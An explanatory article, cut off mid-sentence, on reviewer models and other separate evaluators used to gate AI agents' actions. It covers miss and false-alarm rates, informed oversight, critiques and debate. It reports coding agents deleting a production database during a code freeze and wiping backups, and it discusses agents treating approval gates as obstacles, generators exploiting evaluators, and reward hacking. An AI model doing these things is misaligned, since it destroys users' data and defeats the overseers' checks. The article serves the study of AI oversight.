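# Separate evaluators as a safety mechanism: what the generator-discriminator pattern can and cannot guarantee

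## What the pattern is and what its parts do

In many AI systems, one part produces a text, a plan or a proposed action, and a second part has the sole job of judging it before it takes effect. Control engineers build aircraft safety systems on this division. Developers of language models now apply it to chatbot answers and to agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer.

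Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a typical case, adapted from the company's log of internal incidents. A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a body of code, and it can exist both on a programmer's machine and on the team's shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. In auto mode, such a command goes to a second model before it runs. The second model would block this one because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local copies.

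The agent in this story is the *generator*, the part of the system that produces the output. The second model is the *evaluator*, a separate part that only judges that output. An evaluator that is a language model, as here, is also called a *reviewer model*. The evaluator here also acts as a *gate*, because the command runs only if the evaluator accepts it.

Whether an evaluator is a gate depends on where it is placed. When a Claude Code agent delegates work to a subordinate agent, the same classifier checks both the assignment and the results. It can block the assignment, but it can only attach a warning to the results, so the second check is advisory. An unenforced prohibition is weaker still. Fortune (2025) reported that a coding agent from Replit deleted a live company database during a declared "code and action freeze". The freeze was supposed to prevent any change to production systems,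 but evidently nothing in it blocked the agent.

### From proposal to verdict

Control engineering has the most exact description of the loop. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) divides a control system into a primary controller, responsible for performance, and an assurance mechanism, responsible for safety. The primary controller may be a human pilot, a conventional program or a neural network. It issues a desired input, such as a steering command. The assurance mechanism reads that input and the machine's current state, then issues the input the machine receives. It must keep the machine safe and, within that limit, stay as close as possible to the desired input, so it passes safe commands through unchanged.

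Their opening example is the ground-collision avoidance system of the F-16. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up.

An aircraft's evaluator receives a state and a command, but the designer of a language agent has to choose what the evaluator receives. Anthropic passes on the user's messages and the agent's commands, and removes the agent's own prose and the output of its tools. The agent therefore cannot talk the evaluator into approval, and hostile text in a file the agent has read does not reach the evaluator. The evaluator also loses some context. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the evaluator cannot tell whether the agent looked the job up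 or invented it. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the reviewer in the company's coding agent Codex, describes a fuller transcript that includes the agent's visible updates and relevant tool outputs, but not its hidden reasoning. That reviewer can also run read-only checks.

Neither evaluator reviews every action the agent takes. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit project files without review, and the Codex reviewer judges only requests to leave the sandbox, the restricted environment in which the agent normally works. Neither evaluator can stop damage caused by actions it doesn't review.

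The simplest verdict is yes or no. The Codex reviewer also gives a rationale. In an experiment on building web applications, an engineer at Anthropic had an evaluator grade each stage of the work on several criteria. If any grade fell below the threshold, the stage failed and the evaluator wrote a critique for the generator to act on.

A rejection can end the task, but coding agents usually get another try. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both return the denial to the agent and tell it to find a safer path rather than a way around the block. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from OpenAI's internal use, in which 720 of 10,000 actions reached the reviewer and it denied seven. The agent continued by a safer route after four of those denials and stopped to ask the user after the other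 three. Claude Code turns to the human after three denials in a row or 20 in a session, and shuts the process down if no human is there to ask. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews.

On a rejection, the F-16 instead switches to a safe fallback. This makes the evaluator's job harder, because it has to act while the fallback can still work. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so it satisfies the rule against collisions, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. They therefore distinguish the *constraint set*, all states that break no rule at the moment, from the *safe set*, a smaller group of states from which the controller can keep to the rules for all future time. An evaluator that tested only for the constraint set would approve the car's approach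 until it hit the wall.

The Simplex architecture, a standard design of this kind, builds in the distinction. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a complex, high-performance controller running in parallel with a simpler, conservatively built one. The designer defines a recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can always regain control. The complex controller can then be one that nobody knows how to verify. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) uses a Simplex design to shield a controller trained by imitation, and reports that the system stayed safe when faults were injected.

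Software agents often lack a fallback of this sort. Techzine describes an incident at the company PocketOS in which a coding agent deleted an entire database and all available backups within seconds. The check has to come before such an action, because no later command can undo it and a person reading the log would see it too late.

### Misses and false alarms

An evaluator that gives a yes-or-no verdict can be right in two ways and wrong in two.

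| | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is harmful** | Miss | Correct rejection |
| **Output is harmless** | Correct acceptance | False alarm |

The *miss rate* (false-negative rate) is the share of harmful outputs that the evaluator accepts, or misses divided by the total of the top row. The *false-alarm rate* (false-positive rate) is the share of harmless outputs that it rejects, or false alarms divided by the total of the bottom row. Accuracy alone is not enough to determine either rate. If one output in a thousand is harmful, an evaluator that accepts everything is 99.9% accurate but has a miss rate of 100%.

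Many evaluators score how dangerous an output looks and reject any output that scores above a threshold. In an invented example with 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless outputs, a low threshold might stop 95 of the harmful ones and 200 of the harmless ones, for a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. A higher threshold might stop only 80 of the harmful outputs and 10 of the harmless ones, which changes the miss rate to 20% and the false-alarm rate to 1%. As long as the scores of the two groups overlap, no threshold brings both rates to zero, and lowering one rate without raising the other requires a better evaluator.

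Anthropic's published figures show the same trade-off in a working product, although the two configurations differ in more than their threshold. The first stage of the Claude Code classifier is instructed to err on the side of blocking and gives a quick yes or no. On its own, it has a false-alarm rate of 8.5% and a miss rate of 6.6%. A second stage re-examines whatever the first stage flagged, using step-by-step reasoning, and may release it. With both stages, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.4% and the miss rate rises to 17%. The rates move in these directions because the second stage reviews only flagged actions, so it can release some of them but cannot catch any that the first stage let through.

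On 10,000 harmless commands, the change cuts false alarms from about 850 to about 40. The miss rates are much less certain because they come from 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. A miss rate of 17% is about nine of those cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

Which setting is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In Claude Code, a false alarm usually means one retry, while a miss can destroy a database. That is a reason for a strict gate, but harmless actions far outnumber harmful ones, so a strict gate can interrupt people constantly, and they then find ways around it. Before Auto-review, Codex stopped to ask users for approval, and Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had written rules allowing every command that begins with "python", which lets through almost anything.

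### Blocking, choosing and training

A system can use an evaluator's verdict to block one output, choose among several, or train the generator. The miss rate may differ a lot between these uses because each puts a different *optimization pressure* on the evaluator. Optimization pressure is how strongly the system selects outputs, or trains the generator, to score well with the evaluator.

Blocking puts the least selection pressure on the evaluator. The generator produces an output to serve the user's request, and the evaluator accepts or rejects it. Because nobody picked the output for its effect on the evaluator, a miss rate measured on similar outputs is a fair guide to how often the evaluator will miss. Retries make that rate less reliable as a guide. If each of three attempts at the same harmful goal had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one would pass 43% of the time. Real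 attempts are not independent, since an evaluator will tend to judge similar actions alike, but designers limit the number of tries because each one is another chance for a harmful action to pass. OpenAI cuts the agent off after repeated denials partly to reduce the chance that it games the reviewer.

When the evaluator is used to choose among candidates, the generator produces many, the evaluator scores them all, and the system uses the one with the highest score. This favors outputs that the evaluator overrates. Suppose each candidate has a 1% chance of being a bad output that scores above every good one. With the same evaluator, a system that draws a single candidate returns such an output 1% of the time, while a system that draws 100 and keeps the top scorer returns one 63% of the time.

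Training can apply the most optimization pressure because the evaluator's verdicts change the generator. Each accepted output makes similar outputs more likely, so a generator that exploits an evaluator's mistake once by chance can come to exploit it regularly.

Repeated revision falls somewhere between a retry and training. In the Anthropic engineer's first experiments, a generator designed a web page, an evaluator scored and critiqued it, and the generator revised it, for five to 15 rounds. The model's weights stayed fixed. Scores generally rose, yet the engineer regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one. The phrase "museum quality" in the grading criteria also pulled the designs towards one look. These are one person's impressions rather than measurements, but they are what one would expect if the generator was adapting to what the evaluator scored highly as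 well as improving the design.

### Neighbouring ideas

The engineer took the idea for that loop from generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which helps explain why people confuse the two. A GAN is a pair of neural networks that train together. One generates data, such as images, and the other, the *discriminator*, learns to tell generated data from real data. The generator learns to make the discriminator fail. The discriminator exists to improve the generator, and developers usually discard it after training, so it does not act as a safeguard when the generator is in use.

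In *adversarial training*, developers look for inputs that make a model fail and train the model on them so that it fails less often. Unlike the generator-discriminator pattern, this doesn't add a second component to judge the model's outputs. The two are easy to combine, because the evaluator is also a model and developers can train it the same way.

The word "evaluation" also causes confusion, because in AI policy it usually means a test of a model as a whole, often before release. An explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, covers the main types: capability tests, benchmarks with fixed questions, red-teaming, in which testers try to break the safeguards, and uplift studies, which compare how people perform with and without the model. These tests estimate what a model can do or how people might misuse it, whereas a running evaluator checks each output as the model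 produces it. Hobbs and colleagues count this as a practical advantage in control systems, because engineers don't have to verify the assurance mechanism again whenever someone changes the primary controller. They add that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller itself. A running evaluator also needs testing before use, because its miss rate is measured on test cases and holds only as far as those cases resemble what it checks in use.

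A generator may be a poor checker of its own work, though using it that way would cost less than adding a separate evaluator. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that language models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they do correct when the same errors come from outside. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) puts the average rate of this blind spot at 64.5% across fourteen open models. It also reports that adding the word "Wait" cuts the rate by 89.3%, so the models mostly have the ability to find the error but fail to use it. This result could be read as an argument for better prompts instead of a second model.

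Trębacz and colleagues give a different reason for separation, one that would still apply with a better prompt. Developers optimize the main agent to finish the user's task, so it may treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. A reviewer with a narrower job has less reason to do so, and developers can test and improve its policy separately. The Codex reviewer is itself a Codex agent, so the design separates the role and instructions but not necessarily the underlying abilities. The Anthropic engineer found that this kind of separation did not eliminate leniency by itself. In early runs, the evaluator identified real faults in the software but dismissed them as minor and approved the work. Its grades seemed reasonable only after several rounds of changes to its prompt.

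## When judging an output is easier than producing it

An evaluator built from the same model as the generator is no more capable than the generator, but it can still be useful if its job is easier. The main argument for a separate evaluator is that, in many tasks, checking a proposed answer takes much less work than finding one.

Writing 8051 as a product of two smaller numbers takes more work than checking the answer. The plain method is to try the prime numbers in turn, starting with 2. The first 22 fail, and the next one, 83, divides 8051 exactly to give 97. Confirming the answer "83 × 97" takes only one multiplication. A solver might find the factors faster by noticing that 8051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). The check is the same however the solver found the factors, so the checker doesn't have to know the method or trust the solver. With suitably chosen numbers several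 hundred digits long, a computer can still multiply the factors in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to find them.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, call this gap "verification asymmetry" and give factoring as an example. Language models show something similar. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested models on programming-contest problems and abstract grid puzzles. The stronger models solved 60% to 74% of the problems, but were correct 76% to 91% of the time when judging whether a proposed answer was right. A model that accepted every answer from a copy of itself would be correct about as often as it solves the problems, so the higher accuracy reflects an ability to spot wrong answers.

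### One case or every case

How much easier it is to judge an output than to produce it depends on what the evaluator has to establish. An evaluator can check that a program passes a test by running the test, but to establish that the program never does harm, it has to account for every input the program could receive. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need about 585 years to try them all. A coding agent's command runs on a machine whose files, settings and other programs can vary in far more ways than two numbers can.

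The same difference exists in arithmetic. One multiplication, 83 × 97, confirms that 8051 is not prime. Confirming that 8053 is prime by trial division means trying all 24 primes below 90, though mathematicians have found faster tests. For programs, a classic result in computability theory is that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it ever does some forbidden thing. An evaluator can still settle the question for particular programs, but it may have to understand them as well as their author does, in which case checking is about as hard as writing.

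An evaluator can quickly check a claim about every case if the generator supplies the right evidence. Suppose a planning program has to make x + y as large as possible while keeping x + 2y at or below 4 and 2x + y at or below 5. It proposes x = 2 and y = 1, for a total of 3. The evaluator can easily check that this plan obeys both limits, but it must also confirm that no other plan does better. Adding the two limits gives 3x + 3y ≤ 9, so x + y can't exceed 3 in any of the infinitely many allowed plans. Such evidence is called a *dual certificate*, which Zhou and colleagues give as another example of easy verification.

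The counterpart for software is a proof that a computer can check. But someone has to write the proof and define harm precisely enough for the proof to cover it, and nobody has such a definition for a request like "clean up old branches". Reviewer models therefore assess something narrower, such as whether a command looks like something the user authorized in that situation. This is easier than proving a program harmless, but the result is a judgment that no calculation can confirm.

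### An evaluator that uses the software

Software is a good place to exploit the gap between judging and producing because an evaluator can run the program and see what happens. The Anthropic engineer's web-application experiments, published in March 2026, relied on this. The engineer added an evaluator to the *harness*, the program that coordinates models and their tools, because agents tended to praise their own work confidently even when a person could see that it was mediocre. This was worst in visual design, where no test can determine whether the work is good. The separate evaluator was also lenient at first, but the engineer found it far easier to make it skeptical than to make a generator critical of its own work.

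The harness had three agents. A planner expanded a prompt of one to four sentences into a full specification, and a generator built the application one feature at a time. The evaluator then opened the running application in a browser and clicked through it as a user would. Before each stage, the generator and the evaluator exchanged drafts until they agreed in writing on what would count as finished. For one stage, which included a level editor for games, the agreement listed 27 criteria. The evaluator could then settle many small questions by trying the application, instead of answering one vague question about whether the editor was good.

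The engineer compared the harness with a single agent on a prompt for a retro video game maker. The single agent's application looked reasonable, but characters in its games did not respond to the controls because the connection between two parts of the code was broken. The fault was not visible on the screen, but pressing a key was enough to reveal it. The engineer could play the game in the harness's version, despite some rough physics and a wall that blocked the way.

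It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from the evaluator, because the harness also had a planner and cost over 20 times as much to run, and the comparison covers only one application from each system. This is an engineer's account of product quality, not a controlled safety study. The faults were bugs rather than dangerous actions, and nobody measured a miss rate. Even after tuning, the evaluator missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features it had not tried.

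The evaluator was also useful on fewer tasks once the generator improved. The engineer built the first version around Claude Opus 4.5, then moved to Opus 4.6 and had the evaluator check the finished build instead of each stage. The evaluator was now unnecessary on tasks that the newer model did reliably alone, but it still found real gaps in harder parts of a build. In a music production program that took about four hours and $124 to build, it reported that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. The evaluator was less useful for judging the music itself because the model cannot hear.

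Dropping a check that has stopped finding anything makes sense for quality control, but it is much riskier with a safety gate, because the failures the gate is meant to stop may be rare. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a run of 1,000 actions will contain no harmful ones about 90% of the time, so a clean run is weak evidence that the gate is unnecessary.

### Stronger generators make less visible errors

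A better generator makes fewer errors, but those that remain may be harder to find. Zhou and colleagues tested this with 14 open language models of 2 to 72 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4o, using each model as both generator and evaluator. Twelve benchmarks supplied 2,347 problems in mathematics, 1,196 in general knowledge and 901 in reasoning about text.

Each generator attempted every problem 64 times, which let the researchers measure the generator's strength and the problem's difficulty. They then drew eight attempts per problem from each generator, four right and four wrong where possible. For each judgment, the evaluator received the problem and one of these attempts, but no answer key. The evaluator reasoned in writing, then judged the attempt correct or incorrect.

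If wrong answers stand in for harmful outputs, an evaluator's miss rate is the share of wrong answers it fails to catch. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the larger evaluators, missed 32% of the wrong math solutions from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Miss rates rose with the generator's strength in all three subjects and for nearly all evaluators. To make the comparison fair, the study used only problems on which every generator had produced at least one wrong answer. The generator's strength had much less effect on whether evaluators recognized correct solutions.

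Zhou and colleagues explain the difference by the kinds of errors involved. Weak generators often contradict themselves, which is easy for an evaluator to catch. A strong generator that overlooks a case early on tends to reason consistently from that mistake, so its solution seems coherent even though the answer is wrong. In a separate count, surface-level errors became less common as generators improved, which supports this explanation.

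A higher miss rate doesn't necessarily mean that more errors get through. Suppose, for illustration, that a weak generator makes 50 errors in 100 outputs and a strong one makes 15. At the miss rates above, 16 of the weak generator's errors would pass, compared with 12 or 13 of the strong generator's. The strong generator is still the better choice, but the evaluator catches only two or three of its errors, compared with 34 of the weak generator's. With the strong generator, safety therefore depends mostly on the generator and very little on the evaluator.

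On harder problems, evaluators rejected more correct solutions, while their ability to catch wrong ones showed no consistent trend. Evaluators often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so when their own answer was wrong they rejected a right one. In the hard set, the evaluator's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a correct one. An evaluator that solves the problem again gets little benefit from the fact that checking can be easier than solving.

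Using a stronger evaluator helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where accuracy rose steadily with the evaluator's own problem-solving ability. On hard mathematics, accuracy levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. With strong generators, GPT-4o and the small Qwen2.5-7B performed similarly as evaluators because neither caught many of the errors. Evaluation helped weaker generators much more. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering with GPT-4o cut the gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5.

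Most of these models are now well behind the leading ones, but the researchers found the same trend in error detection when they tested reasoning models and the much larger Qwen3-235B. The direction of the effect therefore seems more reliable than any particular rate. The problems had definite answers, and nobody had instructed the generators to hide their errors. A generator that was trying to deceive the evaluator could do more damage than these figures suggest. Theoretical work from 2025 also finds limits on what a filter can catch when it is much weaker than the model it checks.

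### What the evaluator does not know

Even an evaluator that is more capable than the generator can fail if the generator used information that the evaluator lacks. This is the *informed oversight* problem, which the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano posed. Plagiarism is the standard example. Suppose an AI system is asked to paint an original picture and instead produces a lightly altered copy of an existing one. Judging this output is harder than producing it, because the system needed only one picture to make the copy, while an evaluator would have to compare the result with every existing picture to rule out copying. Greater intelligence doesn't help much, because the evaluator still doesn't know where the picture came from.

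jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, an entry on the wiki of the forum LessWrong, gives a formal version. Let U(y) be the true value of an output y, and let B(y) be the evaluator's score for it. The scores work as intended if B(y) is an *efficient* estimate of U(y) relative to the generator. Roughly, this means that the generator cannot predict whether the evaluator's score is too high or too low. From the generator's point of view, aiming for a high score is then equivalent to aiming for a good output.

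The plagiarism example breaks this condition. Suppose an original picture is worth 1 and a copy 0. An evaluator that cannot tell them apart and expects nine pictures in ten to be original gives every picture a score of 0.9. The generator has information about which kind it produced, so it can predict that the score is 0.1 too low for an original and 0.9 too high for a copy. If copying takes less effort, these scores provide no incentive to paint an original.

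Another of jessicat's examples shows how the missing information makes the check hard. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. It is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose that a good output is the hash of some text beginning with 111. The generator can pick such a text and hash it, but an evaluator that receives only the hash cannot check whether it came from a text of that kind. If the generator also provides the text, the evaluator can easily check the output by hashing the text and comparing the two hashes.

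This solution fails if the rule is reversed, so that a good output is a string that does *not* come from any short text beginning with 111. A randomly chosen string will almost certainly satisfy this rule, but the generator has no text to hand over as evidence, and the evaluator cannot confirm that the choice was random. Many safety claims are likewise claims that something harmful is absent. jessicat gives the example of a cat picture that must not contain a hidden message.

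One remedy is to show the evaluator how the generator produced its output. If an image model looked up a painting and copied it, the evaluator could confirm this from a log of the model's lookups. If the model memorized the painting during training, no such log exists, and someone would have to recover the information from the network itself. The designer could ask the generator to explain its choices, but a full explanation will sometimes lower its score, so a generator trained to score well may learn to leave out the information the evaluator needs.

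Another drawback of explanations is that they can persuade as well as inform. Claude Code therefore withholds the agent's own prose from its reviewer model, which leaves the reviewer with less context.

Alternatively, the evaluator could reject everything it doesn't understand. Some actions have good results for reasons that are hard to discover, so this rule would tend to limit the generator to actions that the evaluator could have justified by itself. That limit may be acceptable for protecting a company's only database, but it is much less acceptable when the purpose of the stronger model is to do work that the evaluator can't do. The rule also assumes that the evaluator can recognize when it has failed to understand something. An evaluator that mistakes a harmful command for a routine one won't reject it under this rule.

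### Critiques

A third model, the critic, can supply some of the missing information by looking for faults and describing them. A mistake may be hard to find from scratch, but once the critic has pointed to it, the evaluator only needs to check that place instead of the whole answer. In an addition problem, for instance, the critique can be one wrong digit and its correct value.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known early experiment at OpenAI, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained language models to summarize some aspect of a text and to criticize such summaries. People who looked for faults with the help of these critiques found about 50% more than people who worked alone. The researchers also had people write misleading summaries with a known flaw, which assisted readers found 50% more often.

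Saunders and colleagues then examined whether models could explain all the faults they could detect. They compared generation, which is producing an answer, with discrimination, which is saying whether an answer has a fault, and critique, which is describing the fault. (Discrimination here has nothing to do with the discriminator in a GAN.) To measure all of these on one scale, they had the model produce two answers and looked at the quality of the one it ended up with:

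- For generation, they took an answer at random.
- For discrimination, they took the answer that the model's own yes-or-no judgment rated higher.
- For critique, they had the model criticize both answers and took the one with the less serious fault, according to a human who read the critiques.

If discrimination gives better answers than generation, the model can distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. If discrimination also does better than critique, the model seems to detect faults that it doesn't describe, or at least not in a way that a person can confirm. Discrimination did better than critique on summaries, by about the same margin for small and large models. Results on simpler tasks varied, and on addition critique did better than discrimination.

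The gap for summaries doesn't prove that the models had detected specific faults that they didn't report. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might recognize a careless author's writing style and predict that the summary is flawed without having found any flaw. The model would then have no specific flaw to report in a critique. A gate could still use the prediction to reject the summary, but a person deciding whether to overrule the gate would learn very little from that prediction.

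Critiques can also be wrong. Saunders and colleagues warn that a misleading critique of a good answer may look like a good critique of a bad one, and some of the faults people found with assistance were minor. A report of no faults is weaker evidence than a report of a fault, because it is again a claim about the whole answer. Critiques therefore give better grounds for rejecting a bad output than for accepting a good one.

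### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. They hoped that if one debater made a false claim, the other could expose it. The judge then has to decide only whether the objection is sound, which should be easier than solving the original problem.

Some of the clearest early gains from debate came from experiments in which the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not. According to Elasky and colleagues, the advantage shrinks when the judge can read it too. Some of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the debaters passing on facts. That would help with informed oversight, but the experiments are weaker evidence that debate can help a judge who has all the facts and can't work out what follows from them.

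Elasky and colleagues tested this second situation with 976 programming problems and 120 grid puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. A proposer gave an answer and argued for it. A critic, another instance of the same model, agreed or disagreed. A weaker model saw the problem, the answer and the arguments, and judged whether the answer was right. They mainly compared this setup with *consultancy*, in which the proposer argues without a critic.

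The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change from consultancy to debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the prompt |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
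| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2, not significant |

In the three pairs that improved, the judges' miss rate (the share of wrong answers they accepted) fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while their false-alarm rate stayed about the same. This is the kind of improvement a safety gate needs, although the errors here were wrong answers to puzzles and programming problems.

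Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Both conditions failed in the two pairs that did not improve. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had worked through the answer for itself in 67% to 82% of the cases the researchers reviewed. With a critic, this fell to between 16% and 31%, because the judge tended to summarize the critic's objection instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. The experiment also can't show which condition matters more, because the two failed together.

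Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. For the pairs that improved, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. A single independent critique may therefore help almost as much as a debate when checking a finished answer, while using less compute. The experiment did not test whether longer debates are more useful for training.

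Debate may help people in cases where it does not help models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had two instances of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. They collected 507 judgments from non-experts across several experiments. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve with consultancy, in which one model argued for one statement.

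The starting figure is low partly because the researchers arranged for about half of the participants to begin with a false belief about the general topic. The final figure is still not far above the 50% expected by chance. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate had not covered. Accuracy on those questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the reported p-value was 1.0, which gives no statistical support for an effect. Groups of people whose votes were weighted differently had the best result, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

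Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. These models started far above the human participants and so had less room to improve, which makes the contrast in the paper's title less clear-cut. Larger panels of model judges did not significantly improve accuracy.

A weak judge may do better if the two models try to resolve their disagreement instead of each trying to win. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two models work through their differences step by step until they agree. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, this procedure beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge, but did worse than debate for two stronger judges, by 3.7% and 2.8%. The paper's explanation is that a weak judge can follow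 a stepwise agreement more easily than it can decide between two sophisticated arguments, while a stronger judge can learn from the conflict. The risk is that the two models agree on the same mistake, and the judge never sees the objection that might have exposed it.

Researchers have also begun to use debate in training. Carro and colleagues credit Kenton and colleagues (2026) with the first evidence that training with debate leads to less reward hacking than standard training on AI feedback. Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Carro and colleagues also cite work in which debaters learned to exploit the judge.

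Overseeing a much stronger model remains difficult with all of these methods. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) compared four oversight games, including debate and a search for backdoors hidden in code. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in strength between the overseer and the system it oversaw, but success rates in all four games fell as that system became stronger.

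## What a safety gate guarantees, in numbers

Critics and debates can lower an evaluator's miss rate, but in none of the experiments did they bring it to zero. How much harm gets through a gate also depends on how often the generator proposes something harmful. Multiplying the two gives the *residual risk*, the share of all outputs that are harmful and still take effect:

residual risk = harm rate among proposals × miss rate

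Suppose a generator produces 10,000 outputs, 10 of them harmful, and the gate misses 10% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

| | Accepted | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| **Harmless** | about 9,890 | about 100 | 9,990 |

The gate cuts the number of harmful outputs that take effect from ten to one. It also raises about 109 alarms, of which only nine, or about 8%, are real. Most of the alarms are false, even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, because there are 999 harmless outputs for every harmful one. At that ratio, 1% of the harmless outputs is far more than 90% of the harmful ones.

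With a safer generator, an even larger share of the alarms are false. If only one output in 10,000 is harmful, the same gate blocks an average of about 100 harmless outputs and 0.9 harmful ones per 10,000, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real.

One harmful pass per 10,000 outputs is an average. If the outputs are independent, the chance that nothing harmful passes in 10,000 outputs is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. The chance of at least one harmful pass is about 63%, and it rises to over 99% after 50,000 outputs. Cutting the 63% to 1% with the same generator would require lowering the miss rate from 10% to about 0.1%. Real failures may come in clusters, because a generator that makes a mistake once may repeat it in similar situations. Clustering makes a run with no harmful passes more likely but leaves the average unchanged, so the runs that do have harmful passes have more of them.

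The formula is exact only if the miss rate applies to the harmful outputs that this generator produces. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, one evaluator missed 32% of a weak model's errors and 83% of a stronger model's. A developer who switched from the weak model to the stronger one but kept using the 32% figure would underestimate the residual risk by more than half.

### What a test can show

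Developers can estimate an evaluator's miss rate by giving it harmful outputs and counting how many it accepts. A perfect score doesn't show that the rate is zero. An evaluator with a true miss rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of catching every one of 300 independent test cases. After 300 cases without a miss, a developer can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 1%.

In general, if a gate misses nothing in n independent trials, its miss rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from solving (1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05 for the miss rate m, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. One miss among the 300 cases would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

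By this rule, showing a miss rate below 0.1% takes 3,000 harmful cases without a miss. The cases must also be independent, so 3,000 rewordings of the same 30 attacks count as closer to 30 trials.

The bound applies only to cases like those in the test. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call random testing statistically valid only if each kind of case is exactly as likely to come up in testing as in real operation, and if the testers have a sound way to tell whether the system handled it correctly. A developer could sample real outputs, but if one in 1,000 is harmful, it would take about three million outputs to collect 3,000 harmful ones. Someone would also have to identify them without relying on the evaluator under test. Writing the harmful cases by hand is much easier, but then the 3/n bound applies only to hand-written cases.

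Littlewood and Rushby consider such testing feasible for failure rates down to about one in 10,000. Aviation needs much lower rates. Suppose 100 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic failures each, then each failure must happen less than about once in a billion hours for the expected number across the fleet to stay below one. Rushby calculates in *On the reliability of Monitored Systems* that testing to this level would take 114,000 years, so engineers need some other kind of evidence.

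### Two shutdown systems at Sizewell B

The strongest known guarantee for a checked system comes from Littlewood and Rushby's paper, which grew out of work in the early 1990s on Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Either of two separate systems can shut down its reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, partly because it also tests its own hardware and manages its spare components. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that such a program had no faults, so it was required to fail on no more than one *demand* in 1,000, where a demand is an occasion when the reactor has to shut down.

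The secondary system is hardwired, does much less, and doesn't depend on software. Either system can shut the reactor down by itself, so the protection fails only if both fail on the same demand.

If the backup also failed on one demand in 1,000, engineers could multiply the two rates and claim one failure in a million only if the failures were independent. Experiments with separately written programs have shown that engineers can't assume independence.

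One reason is that some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each system fails on 10% of the hard ones and on none of the rest. Each system then fails on one demand in 1,000 overall. On a hard demand, however, both fail 10% × 10% = 1% of the time, even if they have nothing else in common. Both therefore fail on one demand in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate that multiplication suggested. The correct formula has an extra term:

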